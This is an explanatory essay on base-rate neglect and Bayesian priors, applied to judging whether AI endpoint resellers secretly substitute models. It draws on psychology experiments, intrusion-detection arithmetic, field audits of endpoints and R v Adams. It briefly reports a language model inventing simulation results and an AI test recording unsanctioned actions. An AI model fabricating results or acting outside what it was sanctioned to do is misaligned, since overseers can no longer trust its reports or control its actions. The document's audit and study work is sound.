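Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore a base rate when it seems irrelevant. Information about the particular case seems more relevant than information about a population, and causal information seems more relevant than purely statistical information. In a study she cites, half of the respondents chose the statement that only the witness's report mattered, although another option explained why the base rate mattered too.

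When Tversky and Kahneman said instead that the two companies were about the same size but Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents, the median answer fell to 60%. The arithmetic was unchanged, but people could now infer from the base rate that Green drivers were reckless. Bar-Hillel obtained a median of 48% by replacing the witness with a weaker-sounding clue, an intercom fitted in 80% of one company's cabs and 20% of the other's. These changes did not always get people to use the base rate. Across seven problems of these two kinds, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%, and 80% was still the most common answer overall.

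An adjudicator who hears that one reseller in ten substitutes models may likewise dismiss the rate as a fact about other companies and consider only this agent's three picks of D. The adjudicator might give the same rate more weight if the accuser explained why resellers substitute models, such as to widen their margin with a cheaper one. Under Bayes' theorem, once the adjudicator knows the rate, that explanation doesn't change the probability that this reseller substituted models.

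### A test for a rare disease

Doctors have made the same error with a test result. Casscells, Schoenberger and Grayboys (1978), whose study Tversky and Kahneman report, asked 20 house officers, 20 fourth-year medical students and 20 attending physicians at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it that has a false-positive rate of 5%. The participants were asked for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if nothing is known about the person's symptoms.

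Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 healthy people test positive, so a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease if the test never misses a case. Of the 60 respondents, 11 gave the correct answer and almost half said 95%. The average answer was 56%. Since 95% is one minus the false-positive rate, many respondents may have committed the prosecutor's fallacy as well as neglecting the base rate.

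The same arithmetic applies to auditors of AI endpoints, who commonly set their tests to flag 5% of honest endpoints. If one operator in 1,000 substitutes a different model, about 2% of flags will be correct, even if the test detects every substitution.

### Natural frequencies

People solve base-rate problems more accurately when they receive counts instead of percentages. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast-cancer screening, where 1% of the women have cancer and the mammogram detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Few people can work out from these percentages that only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. In counts, ten out of 1,000 women have cancer, and eight of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 test positive. So eight of the 107 women who test positive have cancer.

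Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), they gave people without special training 15 problems of this type. Participants used Bayesian reasoning to reach 16% of their answers when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used natural frequencies.

The counts already include the base rate. The eight is small because few women have cancer, so readers don't have to remember to multiply by 1%. This advantage disappears if the writer rescales each group to the same size, as in "80 out of 100 women with cancer test positive, and so do 10 out of 100 women without it", because readers can't tell from these counts that cancer is rare.

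Natural frequencies reduce the error, but more than half of the answers were still wrong with them. In a dispute over an agent, an accuser who presents the evidence in counts also has to state a base rate, which the other side can challenge. The accuser cannot calculate "1.9 deviating records and 9.6 honest ones" without first deciding how many of the 10,000 records come from deviating agents.

### Is neglect really an error?

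Gigerenzer (1991) noted that demonstrations of fallacious judgment had spread from psychology into law, economics and medicine. In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996), Koehler argued that the literature overstated base-rate neglect, because people usually give base rates some weight, and how much depends on the task. He also argued that people outside the laboratory can often dispute which base rate is right, so a departure from the experimenter's answer is not necessarily a mistake.

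The older experiments partly support his first point. The medians of 60% and 48% in the altered cab problems lie between the witness's 80% and the correct 41%, which suggests that many respondents used both the base rate and the witness's accuracy. In an experiment by Ajzen that Tversky and Kahneman describe, respondents estimated the probability that a student had passed an exam. Their estimates averaged 34 percentage points higher when 75% of the class had passed than when 75% had failed. When an investigator had instead selected a sample to have those proportions, the difference was 12 points, which was still significant.

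His second point matters more to an adjudicator. Even the 41% in the cab problem assumes that a Green cab and a Blue cab were equally likely to be in an accident that night. Bar-Hillel similarly says that the proportion of Blue cabs in the part of town where the accident happened, if known, would reasonably replace the citywide figure. If the local figure were only an estimate, the citywide figure would still count. For an AI agent, the comparable group might be all operators, all resellers, or resellers that offer this model at an unusually low price. The narrower groups resemble the accused more closely, but auditors will have tested fewer of their members.

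This uncertainty does not justify leaving the base rate out. Reading the factor of 198 as the odds of deviation assumes that half of all comparable operators deviate, which needs as much evidence as any other base rate. If the evidence supports only a range from 1% to 25%, the table above puts the probability of deviation between 67% and 98.5%, and the adjudicator can check whether the verdict would be the same at both ends.

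### Why false alarms limit a detector

When deviation is rare, improving a test's detection rate helps much less than reducing its false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows this for software that searches computer logs for intrusions. Its example is a hypothetical site with a few dozen workstations that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and each affects ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000.

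Suppose the detector flags every record of an intrusion and one innocent record in 100,000. It raises 20 true alarms and about ten false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms are true. If it flags only 70% of the intrusion records, it raises 14 true alarms and the same ten false ones, and the share falls to 58%. But if it flags every intrusion record and one innocent record in 1,000, it raises 20 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and only 2% of its alarms are true. Axelsson doubted that any detector could keep its false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 and still catch at least half of the intrusions. He also believed that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

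Write $d$ for the detection rate, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $b$ for the base rate. The odds that an alarm is true are

$$\frac{d}{f} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

Raising $d$ from 0.7 to its maximum of 1 multiplies these odds by only 1.43, while reducing $f$ from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 multiplies them by 100.

By the same expression, at least 95% of the flags from an audit of operators are correct only if the false-positive rate $f$ is no more than $\frac{d}{19} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$. The table gives this limit for an audit that detects every deviation. Its last column gives the number of independent trials with honest endpoints, all without a false alarm, that would be needed to establish with 95% confidence that $f$ is within the limit, using the Clopper–Pearson bound from the previous section.

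| Base rate of deviation | Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8% | 170 |
| 1% | 0.053% | about 5,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.0053% | about 57,000 |

The KBF audit had the cleanest record of those in the previous section. It passed 74 such trials, many of which involved the same few models.

Axelsson's figures are assumptions, because he had little data on how often intrusions occur. His base rate is also per log record, and most records have nothing to do with an intrusion, even at a site under attack. In a dispute over one operator, the base rate is the share of operators that deviate, which may be far higher. Automatic monitoring of many agents is closer to Axelsson's case. A marketplace that checked 100,000 honest blocks of 20 decisions every day would find three or more picks of D in about 100 of them. If deviating agents added two more blocks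 with three or more picks of D, about 2% of the alarms would be true, as in Axelsson's worst case.

When the base rate is low, a record that the detector does not flag is almost certainly innocent, but it was almost certainly innocent before the check. In a market where one in 1,000 operators deviates, passing an audit barely raises the probability that an operator is honest, which was already 99.9%.

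Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, re-examined Axelsson's argument and called for analyzing false positives as deeply as true positives. For an agent, this suggests treating a suspicious log as a reason to investigate further. At a base rate of 0.1%, one log with three picks of D raises the probability of deviation to 16.5%. If 20 new decisions again include exactly three picks of D, the probability rises to 97.5%, assuming the claimed policy and the 10% substitute are the only possible explanations.

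That last condition is hard to meet. Suppose 1% of honest operators use a permitted setting that produces D as often as the substitute does. The Bayes factor then cannot exceed 100, so at this base rate the probability of deviation stays below about 9%, however long the log is.

### Language models on base-rate problems

A language model may serve as the adjudicator or do the adjudicator's calculations. Whether it combines base rates and evidence correctly depends largely on whether it can reason by writing out intermediate steps before it answers.

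*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this with invented proteins, so that models could not rely on remembered facts. The prompt gave the prior probability of each of eight protein classes, the exact probabilities linking classes to measurements, and the results of up to six experiments. The model had to state the posterior probability of each class. Without reasoning, all five models tested were inaccurate. The newer ones often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

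In a harder version, the probabilities had to be simulated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning but no way to run code, set the problem up correctly, but the transcripts show that it then invented simulation results or used overly crude approximations. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right posterior. An adjudicator who receives a Bayes factor from a model should therefore ask for the code and rerun it.

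Filbry and colleagues also found that models' probability estimates are inconsistent across conversations. They asked for probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above one threshold and above a higher one, and checked whether the answers obeyed the rules of probability. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the sets of answers broke the rule when they asked each question in a separate chat. Violations were much less common when they asked all the questions in one chat. A prior from one session and a likelihood from another may therefore not belong to any consistent set of beliefs.

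Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models learn probabilities from labelled examples and then choose an action based on penalties stated in the prompt. In the simplest version, the examples had no distinguishing features, so the models only had to read off a base rate and act on it. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no consequential errors when the examples had no features or one feature. Gemini and Claude made such errors when there were five features, mainly because they misjudged the probability.

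Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 also had trouble with the decision itself, choosing the best action only 87% to 90% of the time even when Sun and colleagues gave it the correct probability. An adjudicator must similarly turn a probability of deviation into a verdict, weighing the harm of condemning an honest operator against the harm of clearing a dishonest one.

Warning a model about bias does not reliably reduce it. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on judgment problems covering base rates, anchoring, sunk costs and preference for the status quo. Prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy across the set by 4.4%. Because this result combines all the problem types and comes from older models, it does not show how much a warning would affect a current model's answers to base-rate problems.

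All of these tests supplied the information needed for the prior. In a real dispute, the file may contain a Bayes factor but no base rate, and a model would have to notice that the base rate is missing. People given a problem similar to the cab problem, but without a base rate, showed no sign of noticing.

A model might also reject a base rate as unfair. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then updated it after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. Their answers were close to what Bayes' theorem gives for their own estimates. This is a weak test of whether they use priors, because in at least 99% of trials they estimated that no nurses perform surgery,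 so the surgeon had to be the doctor regardless of the prior.

In a second study, the models answered similar questions about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated someone who had said that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who performed surgery. On scales from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1, while human participants gave medians of 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the same kind of reasoning. That charge is open to doubt, because if nurses never perform surgery, as the models maintained in the first study, both people are certainly doctors and the statement is false.

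The low ratings for fairness are still a concern. An accuser who tells a model that resellers of a certain kind often substitute models is also judging an individual reseller partly by its group. Vitali and Banaji tested only gender and occupation, so we don't know whether a model would treat a base rate for operators as evidence or as prejudice.

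## Prior deviation rates across operators

The base rates in the examples so far were all assumptions. The nearest thing to a measured rate comes from researchers' audits of publicly sold endpoints. These audits count the endpoints that failed a test, and that count may be higher or lower than the number that deviated.

### Field audits of endpoints

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran them, each serving one or more of four Llama models from Meta. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the models themselves and use the MET test to compare their replies with those from the endpoints. They flagged an endpoint only if its replies matched neither the full-precision model nor the common 16-bit version.

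MET flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, or 35%. These included all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four and two of Groq's four. MET flagged none of the four each at Azure, Deepinfra and Together. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that the company did not see the results before publication.) Some differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

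Zhang and colleagues looked for resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where they get them. They collected resellers' addresses from the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences, then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 services, used in 187 papers, and audited three, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models.

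Each of the three resellers sold eight models, making 24 endpoints. In 11 of them (46%), the LLMmap fingerprint matched a model other than the advertised one. The resellers had five, two and four mismatches. At two resellers, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the more expensive GPT-5. A reseller has little reason to make that substitution, so LLMmap may have confused two related models.

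Fang and colleagues ran their KBF audit on 28 endpoints from six unnamed relay platforms. It flagged seven (25%), two of them close to the threshold. The flagged share ranged from 0 of 6 endpoints on one platform to 2 of 5 on another. Six of the seven flagged endpoints claimed to serve Claude models. Adding five more platforms brought the total to 12 of 42 (29%), and 10 of the 12 were Claude endpoints.

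### From alarm rates to deviation rates

A flagged share mixes detected deviations with false alarms. Let $b$ be the share of endpoints that deviate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The flagged share is then

$$r = b\,d + (1-b)\,f$$

and solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \frac{r - f}{d - f}$$

The published error rates for these audits give quite different answers:

| Audit | Flagged share | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Corrected share |
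|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 11 of 24 | 3% | 95% | 47% |
| LLMmap | 11 of 24 | 31% | 95% | 23% |
| KBF | 7 of 28 | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| KBF | 7 of 28 | 9.5% | 100% | 17% |
| MET | 11 of 31 | 1% | 100% | 35% |
| MET | 11 of 31 | 1% | 77% | 45% |

For LLMmap, Zhang and colleagues measured the 3% rate, and Fang and colleagues measured the 31% rate. Using 31% instead of 3% halves the estimate. For KBF, the 9.5% is the upper bound from 30 clean trials. For MET, the 1% is the rate that the test's threshold is set to allow, and the 77% is the test's median detection rate in simulations with compressed or watermarked models. Those simulations used a looser threshold than the field audit. If the field audit missed deviations at a higher rate than the simulations did, the true share was above 45%.

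Some published error rates cannot apply to the endpoints in the sample. Fang and colleagues found that LLMmap had a 63% false-positive rate under varied configurations. At that rate, it would flag about 63% of endpoints even if all were honest, but it flagged only 46% of the resellers' endpoints, so the formula gives a negative share of dishonest endpoints. Unless the number of flags was unusually low by chance, conditions at the three resellers must have been easier for LLMmap than those in the test.

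Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If the 24 endpoints were independent, 11 failures would be compatible with a long-run failure rate anywhere from 26% to 67%. After correction, the range becomes 25% to 70% with the lower false-positive rate and 0% to 56% with the higher one. The real uncertainty is greater because eight endpoints at one reseller may all depend on the same supplier.

The share of endpoints flagged also depends on the audit. Wang and colleagues ran three audits on the same nine endpoints, which served open-weight models through the marketplace OpenRouter. MET rejected eight, RUT seven and AgentProv two. Correcting each share for that audit's false-positive rate under added system prompts, and assuming perfect detection, gives estimated deviation rates of 67%, 52% and 17%.

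Nine endpoints are too few for precise estimates, and the audits respond to different changes. In a separate test of two models compressed to 4 bits per weight, MET and RUT rejected both, while AgentProv rejected only one. Whether AgentProv missed a deviation or MET and RUT raised false alarms depends on what the operator promised.

The share of endpoints rejected can vary within a single audit, depending on the questions used. Zhang and colleagues also ran MET on their 24 endpoints, and it rejected 11 on competition mathematics problems and 16 on graduate-level science questions.

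### What the audits do not measure

None of these teams drew a random sample of the market. Gao and colleagues mostly tested established companies. Zhang and colleagues tested three resellers that are popular in academic code and decline to generalise to the other 14. This selection could bias the estimated deviation rate up or down, because popular resellers have more customers to lose but also attract more attention from researchers who suspect substitution.

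An adjudicator also needs to know whether a rate counts endpoints or companies. MET flagged 35% of endpoints, but five of the nine companies had at least one flagged endpoint, as did all three resellers and four of the six relay platforms. In a dispute over one agent on one endpoint, the share of endpoints is the relevant figure, because the share of companies with any flagged endpoint would overstate the prior.

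No comparable rate appears to have been published for whole agents. An agent's operator can deviate in ways that an endpoint audit does not cover, such as adding undisclosed instructions or changing the tool list. One of the nearest figures comes from a 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). That figure measures misconduct under test conditions rather than deviation from a claimed policy, so it cannot serve as the prior.

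Auditors could measure at least part of the missing rate by using KBF's questions to estimate how many agents run on a model other than the one claimed. Fang and colleagues sent these questions to models through the coding agents Claude Code, OpenClaw and Codex, and in all four configurations the answers were consistent with the model that was actually running. This method would not reveal most hidden instructions.

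Tool-choice audits may be harder to transfer. When Wang and colleagues added an agent framework's instructions to six unchanged models, AgentProv wrongly rejected two of them.

### A prior for one operator

Suppose an adjudicator has settled on 10% as the average deviation rate in a market. Auditors have checked operator A 30 times and confirmed no deviations, and have checked operator B 10 times and confirmed three. Using each operator's own rate as the prior gives 0% for A and 30% for B. The 0% is unreasonable because no evidence could ever raise it, and the 30% is based on only ten audits. Using 10% for both ignores the audit results.

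Partial pooling is a compromise in which an operator's own record counts for more as it grows. It starts with a distribution of deviation rates across operators. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, written Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$), whose average is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(2, 18) has an average of 10% and puts 95% of operators between about 1% and 26%. If auditors then confirm $k$ deviations in $n$ independent audits of an operator, the expected rate for that operator is

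$$\frac{2 + k}{20 + n}$$

The prior therefore has the same weight as 20 earlier audits with two deviations. The first operator's rate is 2/50, or 4%, and the second's is 5/30, or 17%. If a new log then has a Bayes factor of 14 for deviation, the three methods lead to these probabilities:

| | Own record only | Market average only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 deviations in 30 audits: prior | 0% | 10% | 4% |
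| After a Bayes factor of 14 | 0% | 61% | 37% |
| 3 deviations in 10 audits: prior | 30% | 10% | 17% |
| After a Bayes factor of 14 | 86% | 61% | 74% |

With partial pooling, the same log leaves the first operator more likely honest than not and the second probably deviating.

The weight of 20 audits is an assumption, and the adjudicator should base it on how much operators differ. If operators are all alike, the market average is the best guide to each, but if they vary widely, even a short record should outweigh the average. The spread differs between the field audits. Seven of the companies that Gao and colleagues tested had four endpoints each, with 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 flags. If all seven had the same underlying rate, the variance of these counts would be about 0.9, but it is 2.6. A beta distribution that reproduces this spread has a weight of less than one audit. On the relay platforms,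 the spread is no wider than chance would produce. At a common rate of 25%, a platform with six endpoints would have no flags 18% of the time.

Four flags at one company may result from a single decision, such as using the same compressed format for every model. Counting them as four independent deviations would exaggerate both the company's rate and the differences between companies.

The formula also requires confirmed deviations, such as those the operator has admitted or a replay has established. If the adjudicator counts flags instead, honest operators accumulate a bad record through false alarms. At AgentProv's false-positive rate of 1 in 15 under added system prompts, an honest operator would average two flags in 30 audits. Clean audits are imperfect evidence too, because an operator who replaces the model on only some requests can pass them.

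Records also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reseller that passes their checks in one period may not stay consistent, since resellers may change suppliers without notice. An adjudicator could give old audits less weight. Counting each of the 30 clean audits as half raises the first operator's prior from 4% to 5.7%.

### Choosing the comparison group

To use the 10% average, the adjudicator must know which operators to average over, but every operator belongs to many groups. The KBF audit of all eleven platforms flagged 10 of the 21 endpoints that claimed to serve Claude models and 2 of the 21 others. If we count flags as deviations, the prior is 48% for a relay endpoint sold as Claude and about 10% for one sold as another model. A Bayes factor of 14 raises these probabilities of deviation to 93% and 60%.

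Flag rates for the Claude endpoints also differed by price. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low price and a higher one. Fang and colleagues flagged the cheap version on five of the seven and the more expensive version on one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they flagged the cheap version on two platforms and the more expensive version on one. A customer who bought the cheap version of Opus could argue for a prior of 71%, while an operator accused over the more expensive version could argue for 14%.

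Seven platforms are too few to settle either rate. Five flags in seven are compatible with a long-run rate between 29% and 96%, and one in seven with a rate between 0.4% and 58%. Price is also a doubtful basis for a prior on other platforms. Across their 24 endpoints, Zhang and colleagues found that a reseller's price relative to the official one did not predict how much accuracy its customers lost. This result does not contradict the difference between tiers on the same platform, because they compared different resellers and models and measured accuracy rather than identity.

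The adjudicator can also apply partial pooling to groups, moving the rate for cheap Claude endpoints part of the way towards the rate for all Claude endpoints, and the rate for all Claude endpoints part of the way towards the rate for the whole market. Smaller groups' rates move further. The adjudicator then doesn't have to rely on a single group, but does have to estimate how much the groups differ, which data can help with.

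Each side will still propose the group that suits it. Fixing the group before anyone computes the Bayes factor prevents either side from choosing it for its effect on the verdict. If two groups remain defensible and lead to different verdicts, the case needs more evidence about the operator.

### How the case came to attention

Adjudicators see operators that someone has complained about, not a random selection. What prompted the complaint determines whether they can legitimately raise the prior on the grounds that complaints are often justified.

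Suppose a marketplace tests 1,000 operators, 100 of whom deviate, and its test flags 70% of those who deviate and 5% of the rest. The marketplace then sends an adjudicator 70 deviating operators and 45 honest ones, so 61% of the accusations are correct. Combining the 10% base rate with the flag's Bayes factor of 14 gives the same 61%. If an adjudicator learns from experience that 61% of such accusations are correct, uses that as the prior and then applies the factor of 14, the result is 96%. This counts the flag twice, because the 61% already reflects the fact that every accused operator was flagged.

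Two consistent calculations are possible. The adjudicator can start from the rate among all operators tested and apply the Bayes factor of the flag, or start from the rate among flagged operators and apply Bayes factors only for evidence that played no part in the flag. A complaint that began with something other than the flag, such as a former employee's statement that the operator had switched models, justifies raising the prior before anyone examines the log.

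The same evidence can enter twice in less obvious ways:

- The disputed log may already be part of the operator's record. If it is one of the three deviations in ten audits, the correct record is two in nine. The prior falls from 17% to 14%, and the final probability from 74% to 69%.
- A low price may determine the comparison group and then appear again as a separate reason for suspicion.
- Several papers may report one audit. Wang and colleagues cite both the 11 of 31 Llama endpoints and the 46% failure rate among the resellers' endpoints, but citing them adds no new observations.

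### Objections to operator-specific priors

Many people will see a group rate as guilt by association, because it makes an honest reseller more suspect when its competitors cheat. The harm to honest operators can be large. Suppose the adjudicator upholds an accusation when the probability of deviation reaches 95%. The accuser then needs a Bayes factor of only 7.6 against an operator with a prior of 71%, but 171 against one with a prior of 10%. Even if the accuser fixes the alternative hypothesis in advance, up to 13% of honest logs could reach a Bayes factor of 7.6, while at most 0.6% could reach 171.

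Ignoring group rates would remove this difference, but it would produce more wrong verdicts overall because the adjudicator would be discarding relevant information. A better safeguard is to require a minimum Bayes factor from every accuser in addition to a high final probability. A minimum of 100 would limit wrongful findings to one honest log in 100 in every group, and no operator could lose a case mainly because its group has a high deviation rate. However, some accusations that are probably correct would fail.

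The presumption of innocence makes more sense as a rule about who must prove the case and how strongly than as a prior probability, so a prior of 10% or more need not violate it. As a probability, a complete presumption of innocence would be a prior of zero, which no evidence could overcome. A 95% threshold already implies that condemning an honest operator is 19 times worse than clearing a dishonest one. An adjudicator who also sets the prior below what the evidence supports protects the operator a second time, by an amount neither side can see. The accuser should still have to justify the base rate, as with any other part of the case.

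Newcomers have no record, so partial pooling gives them the market average. A new honest operator starts with a prior of 10%, while an established one with 30 clean audits is at 4%. Ten clean audits reduce this disadvantage by lowering the newcomer's prior to 6.7%, at which a Bayes factor of 14 gives a 50% probability of deviation instead of 61%. Wang and colleagues put the cost of an AgentProv audit well below one dollar at typical prices. The auditor has to choose the time, because an operator who knows when an audit will take place can serve the claimed model until it is over.

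Dishonest operators also have a reason to start over, because one with three deviations in ten audits can change its name and return to a prior of 10%. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who did not disclose verifiable identities, and four had shut down by the time of writing. There is no evidence that any of them reopened under a new name, but customers would have had difficulty noticing if one had.

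Records should therefore follow the legal entity or owner, where known. For operators who stay anonymous, the adjudicator can use the deviation rate among anonymous newcomers, a group that would include any old operators with new names. If that rate were 20%, a Bayes factor of 14 would raise the probability of deviation to 78%, slightly more than the renamed operator would have faced under its old name. Using this rate would also disadvantage honest anonymous newcomers, although they could avoid it by identifying themselves.

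### R v Adams

English courts have considered whether lay people should use a formula to combine a prior with statistical evidence. In *R v Adams*, the prosecution accused Denis Adams of rape based on a DNA match. It put the probability that an unrelated man would match at 1 in 200 million, while the defence argued for 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million. All the other evidence favoured Adams. The victim had described a man in his twenties, but Adams was 37 and she thought he looked about forty. She did not pick him out at an identity parade, and his girlfriend said he had spent the night with her.

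The defence wanted the jury to weigh this evidence against the match, so it called the statistician Peter Donnelly to explain Bayes' theorem. The judge told the jurors that they could use the theorem if they wished, and they convicted Adams. In 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not told the jurors what to do if they preferred not to use it.

For the retrial, experts from both sides prepared a questionnaire for the jurors. One question was how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely if he was not. The jurors could write their answers in boxes and combine them with a formula. The second jury also convicted him. The Court of Appeal dismissed a further appeal in 1997 and strongly criticised the use of Bayes' theorem in the courtroom.

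The court advised judges to tell the jury how many people in Britain would be expected to match, as well as the match probability. At 1 in 20 million, that would be about two or three people besides the defendant. The jury should then decide from the rest of the evidence whether the defendant or one of those people was the source. This makes the same comparison as Bayes' theorem, but jurors do not have to put numbers on the other evidence.

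The probability that Adams was the source depended heavily on the disputed match probability. Among 60 million people, the prosecution's figure of 1 in 200 million implies 0.3 other matches on average, and the lowest defence figure of 1 in 2 million implies 30. If everyone had been equally likely to be the source beforehand, the match would have raised the probability that it was Adams to 77% on the prosecution's figure and 3% on the defence's. The evidence in his favour would then have lowered either number. Both calculations assume unrelated people, but Adams had a half-brother in his twenties, who was more likely than a stranger to share the profile, and nobody tested the half-brother.

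*R v Adams* concerns juries in criminal trials and does not bind a private panel or a marketplace that judges AI operators. The court's worry about asking lay people to invent probabilities still applies to a panel member asked to guess how often resellers substitute models. However, auditors can supply counts for operators, such as three confirmed deviations in ten audits, and the panel can examine how the auditors obtained them.

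## Reporting a Bayes factor to an adjudicator

In *R v Adams*, the Court of Appeal doubted that jurors should combine numbers with a formula. An adjudicator given a Bayes factor faces a smaller version of the same task, because they must multiply it by some prior odds before it can support a verdict. Psychologists have studied how people handle such numbers mainly by giving mock jurors short criminal cases with forensic evidence. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on a dispute over an AI agent, so the results apply there only by analogy.

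### How people misread a likelihood ratio

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, recruited 541 American adults online to judge a man accused of a sexual assault. The police had seen him near the scene, but the victim could not identify him and he had a plausible alibi. Participants first gave a verdict on the understanding that a forensic test had been inconclusive. They then had to suppose that the test had linked him to the crime through either DNA or a shoeprint. An expert described the strength of this evidence in one of three ways:

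- the probability that a random person or shoe would match (1 in 100 or 1 in 1 million)
- a likelihood ratio (100 or 1 million)
- words ("moderate support" or "very strong support")

Participants then judged whether various statements correctly interpreted the testimony. One wrong statement was that the DNA was a million times more likely to have come from the suspect than from a random person. The expert who used the ratio had said that the test results were a million times more likely if the DNA came from the suspect. Of the participants who heard the ratio, 91% accepted the wrong statement, compared with 57% of those who heard the match probability and 18% of those who heard only words.

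The low error rate among participants who were given words is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wrong statement contained a number they had never heard. Thompson and Newman found that people tended to accept a statement when it sounded like the expert's own, so more of these participants might have accepted a purely verbal version of the error.

Participants rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average, so an adjudicator's confidence is a poor check on their understanding. Verdicts also differed with the error people made. Of those who accepted a transposed statement but not the defence attorney's fallacy, 32% voted to convict, compared with 3% of those who accepted only the defence attorney's fallacy. The experiment does not show whether the error or the leaning towards a verdict came first, since someone already inclined to convict may find the transposed statement more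 convincing.

Legal professionals make mistakes with these numbers too. The method of testing people with correct and fallacious statements comes from de Keijser and Elffers (2012), who used it with judges, lawyers and forensic scientists. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) note that judges misunderstand likelihood ratios in many rulings, and call the English Court of Appeal's 2010 decision in *R v T* an infamous example.

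### Too little weight, or weight in the wrong direction

In most experiments, people who accept the transposed statement underreact to the evidence, although they would be expected to overreact. Morrison and colleagues, including Thompson and Martire, two of the main experimenters in the field, reviewed 17 papers. They compared people's estimates of the odds of guilt before and after the testimony to find the likelihood ratio that would justify the change. When the testimony stated a ratio of 1 million, the median ratio calculated this way was often below 10. People underreacted similarly when the testimony used match probabilities or words.

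The way experimenters collect answers explains some of this shortfall. Someone who answers in whole percentages from 1 to 99 can change their odds by a factor of at most 9,801, however strong the evidence. But the shortfall also appears with modest ratios. In a 2021 experiment by Bali and colleagues, the stated ratio was 100, and the median change corresponded to a ratio of less than 10 in all three formats.

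A small change can also be reasonable, because a juror may doubt the laboratory. Thompson and Newman allowed for this by asking each participant for the probability of a coincidental match ($m$), a false report by the laboratory ($f$) and planted evidence ($u$). They then calculated the likelihood ratio implied by the participant's own answers:

$$\frac{1}{u + m(1-u) + f(1-m)(1-u)}$$

The formula assumes that a guilty or framed man is certain to match. Participants who stated their odds of guilt as a number changed them by a median factor of only 1.5, although their own estimates implied a median ratio of 98. Those who ticked a box on a 17-step scale from "impossible" to "certain" changed their odds more. Their changes were close to what their own estimates implied for DNA, but too small by a factor of about 30 for the shoeprint.

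Although the expert had conceded in cross-examination that his figure covered only coincidence, participants who heard the more impressive figures also gave lower estimates for laboratory error and planted evidence. An adjudicator could similarly assume that a factor of 198 already allows for undisclosed settings and analysts' mistakes. A caveat may not correct this, so the report should give a factor recalculated to allow for them.

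People may also distinguish ratios only coarsely. In one experiment in the review, average estimates of guilt were about the same for ratios of 5 and 55, and about the same for 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation of results from several studies, that people respond as if there were a single step somewhere between 100 and 450. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an adjudicator might treat factors of 18 and 62 alike, although with a 5% base rate they lead to probabilities of 49% and 77%.

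Weak evidence can move people the wrong way. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments based on a larceny trial, with 494 and 411 participants. When an expert's evidence weakly supported guilt, participants tended to become less convinced that the accused was guilty. This happened mostly when the expert described the evidence's strength in words, and only with evidence against the accused. Martire and colleagues think expectations explain the effect, which would mean that people who hear "weak support" from a prosecution expert mainly notice that they had expected stronger evidence.

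In the running example, a substitute that picks tool D 2% of the time gives a Bayes factor of 6.7. That should raise a 10% prior probability of deviation to 43%, yet an adjudicator who sees this factor reported as "weak support for deviation" might become less suspicious of the operator.

### Whether an explanation helps

Experts could explain what a likelihood ratio is and how to use it. Of the papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, only a 2025 experiment by William Thompson and colleagues tested such an explanation. Participants watched video testimony that gave a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000, and some also received an explanation. Many started with even odds of guilt, for which Bayes' theorem and the prosecutor's fallacy give the same answer, so their answers could not show whether they had understood.

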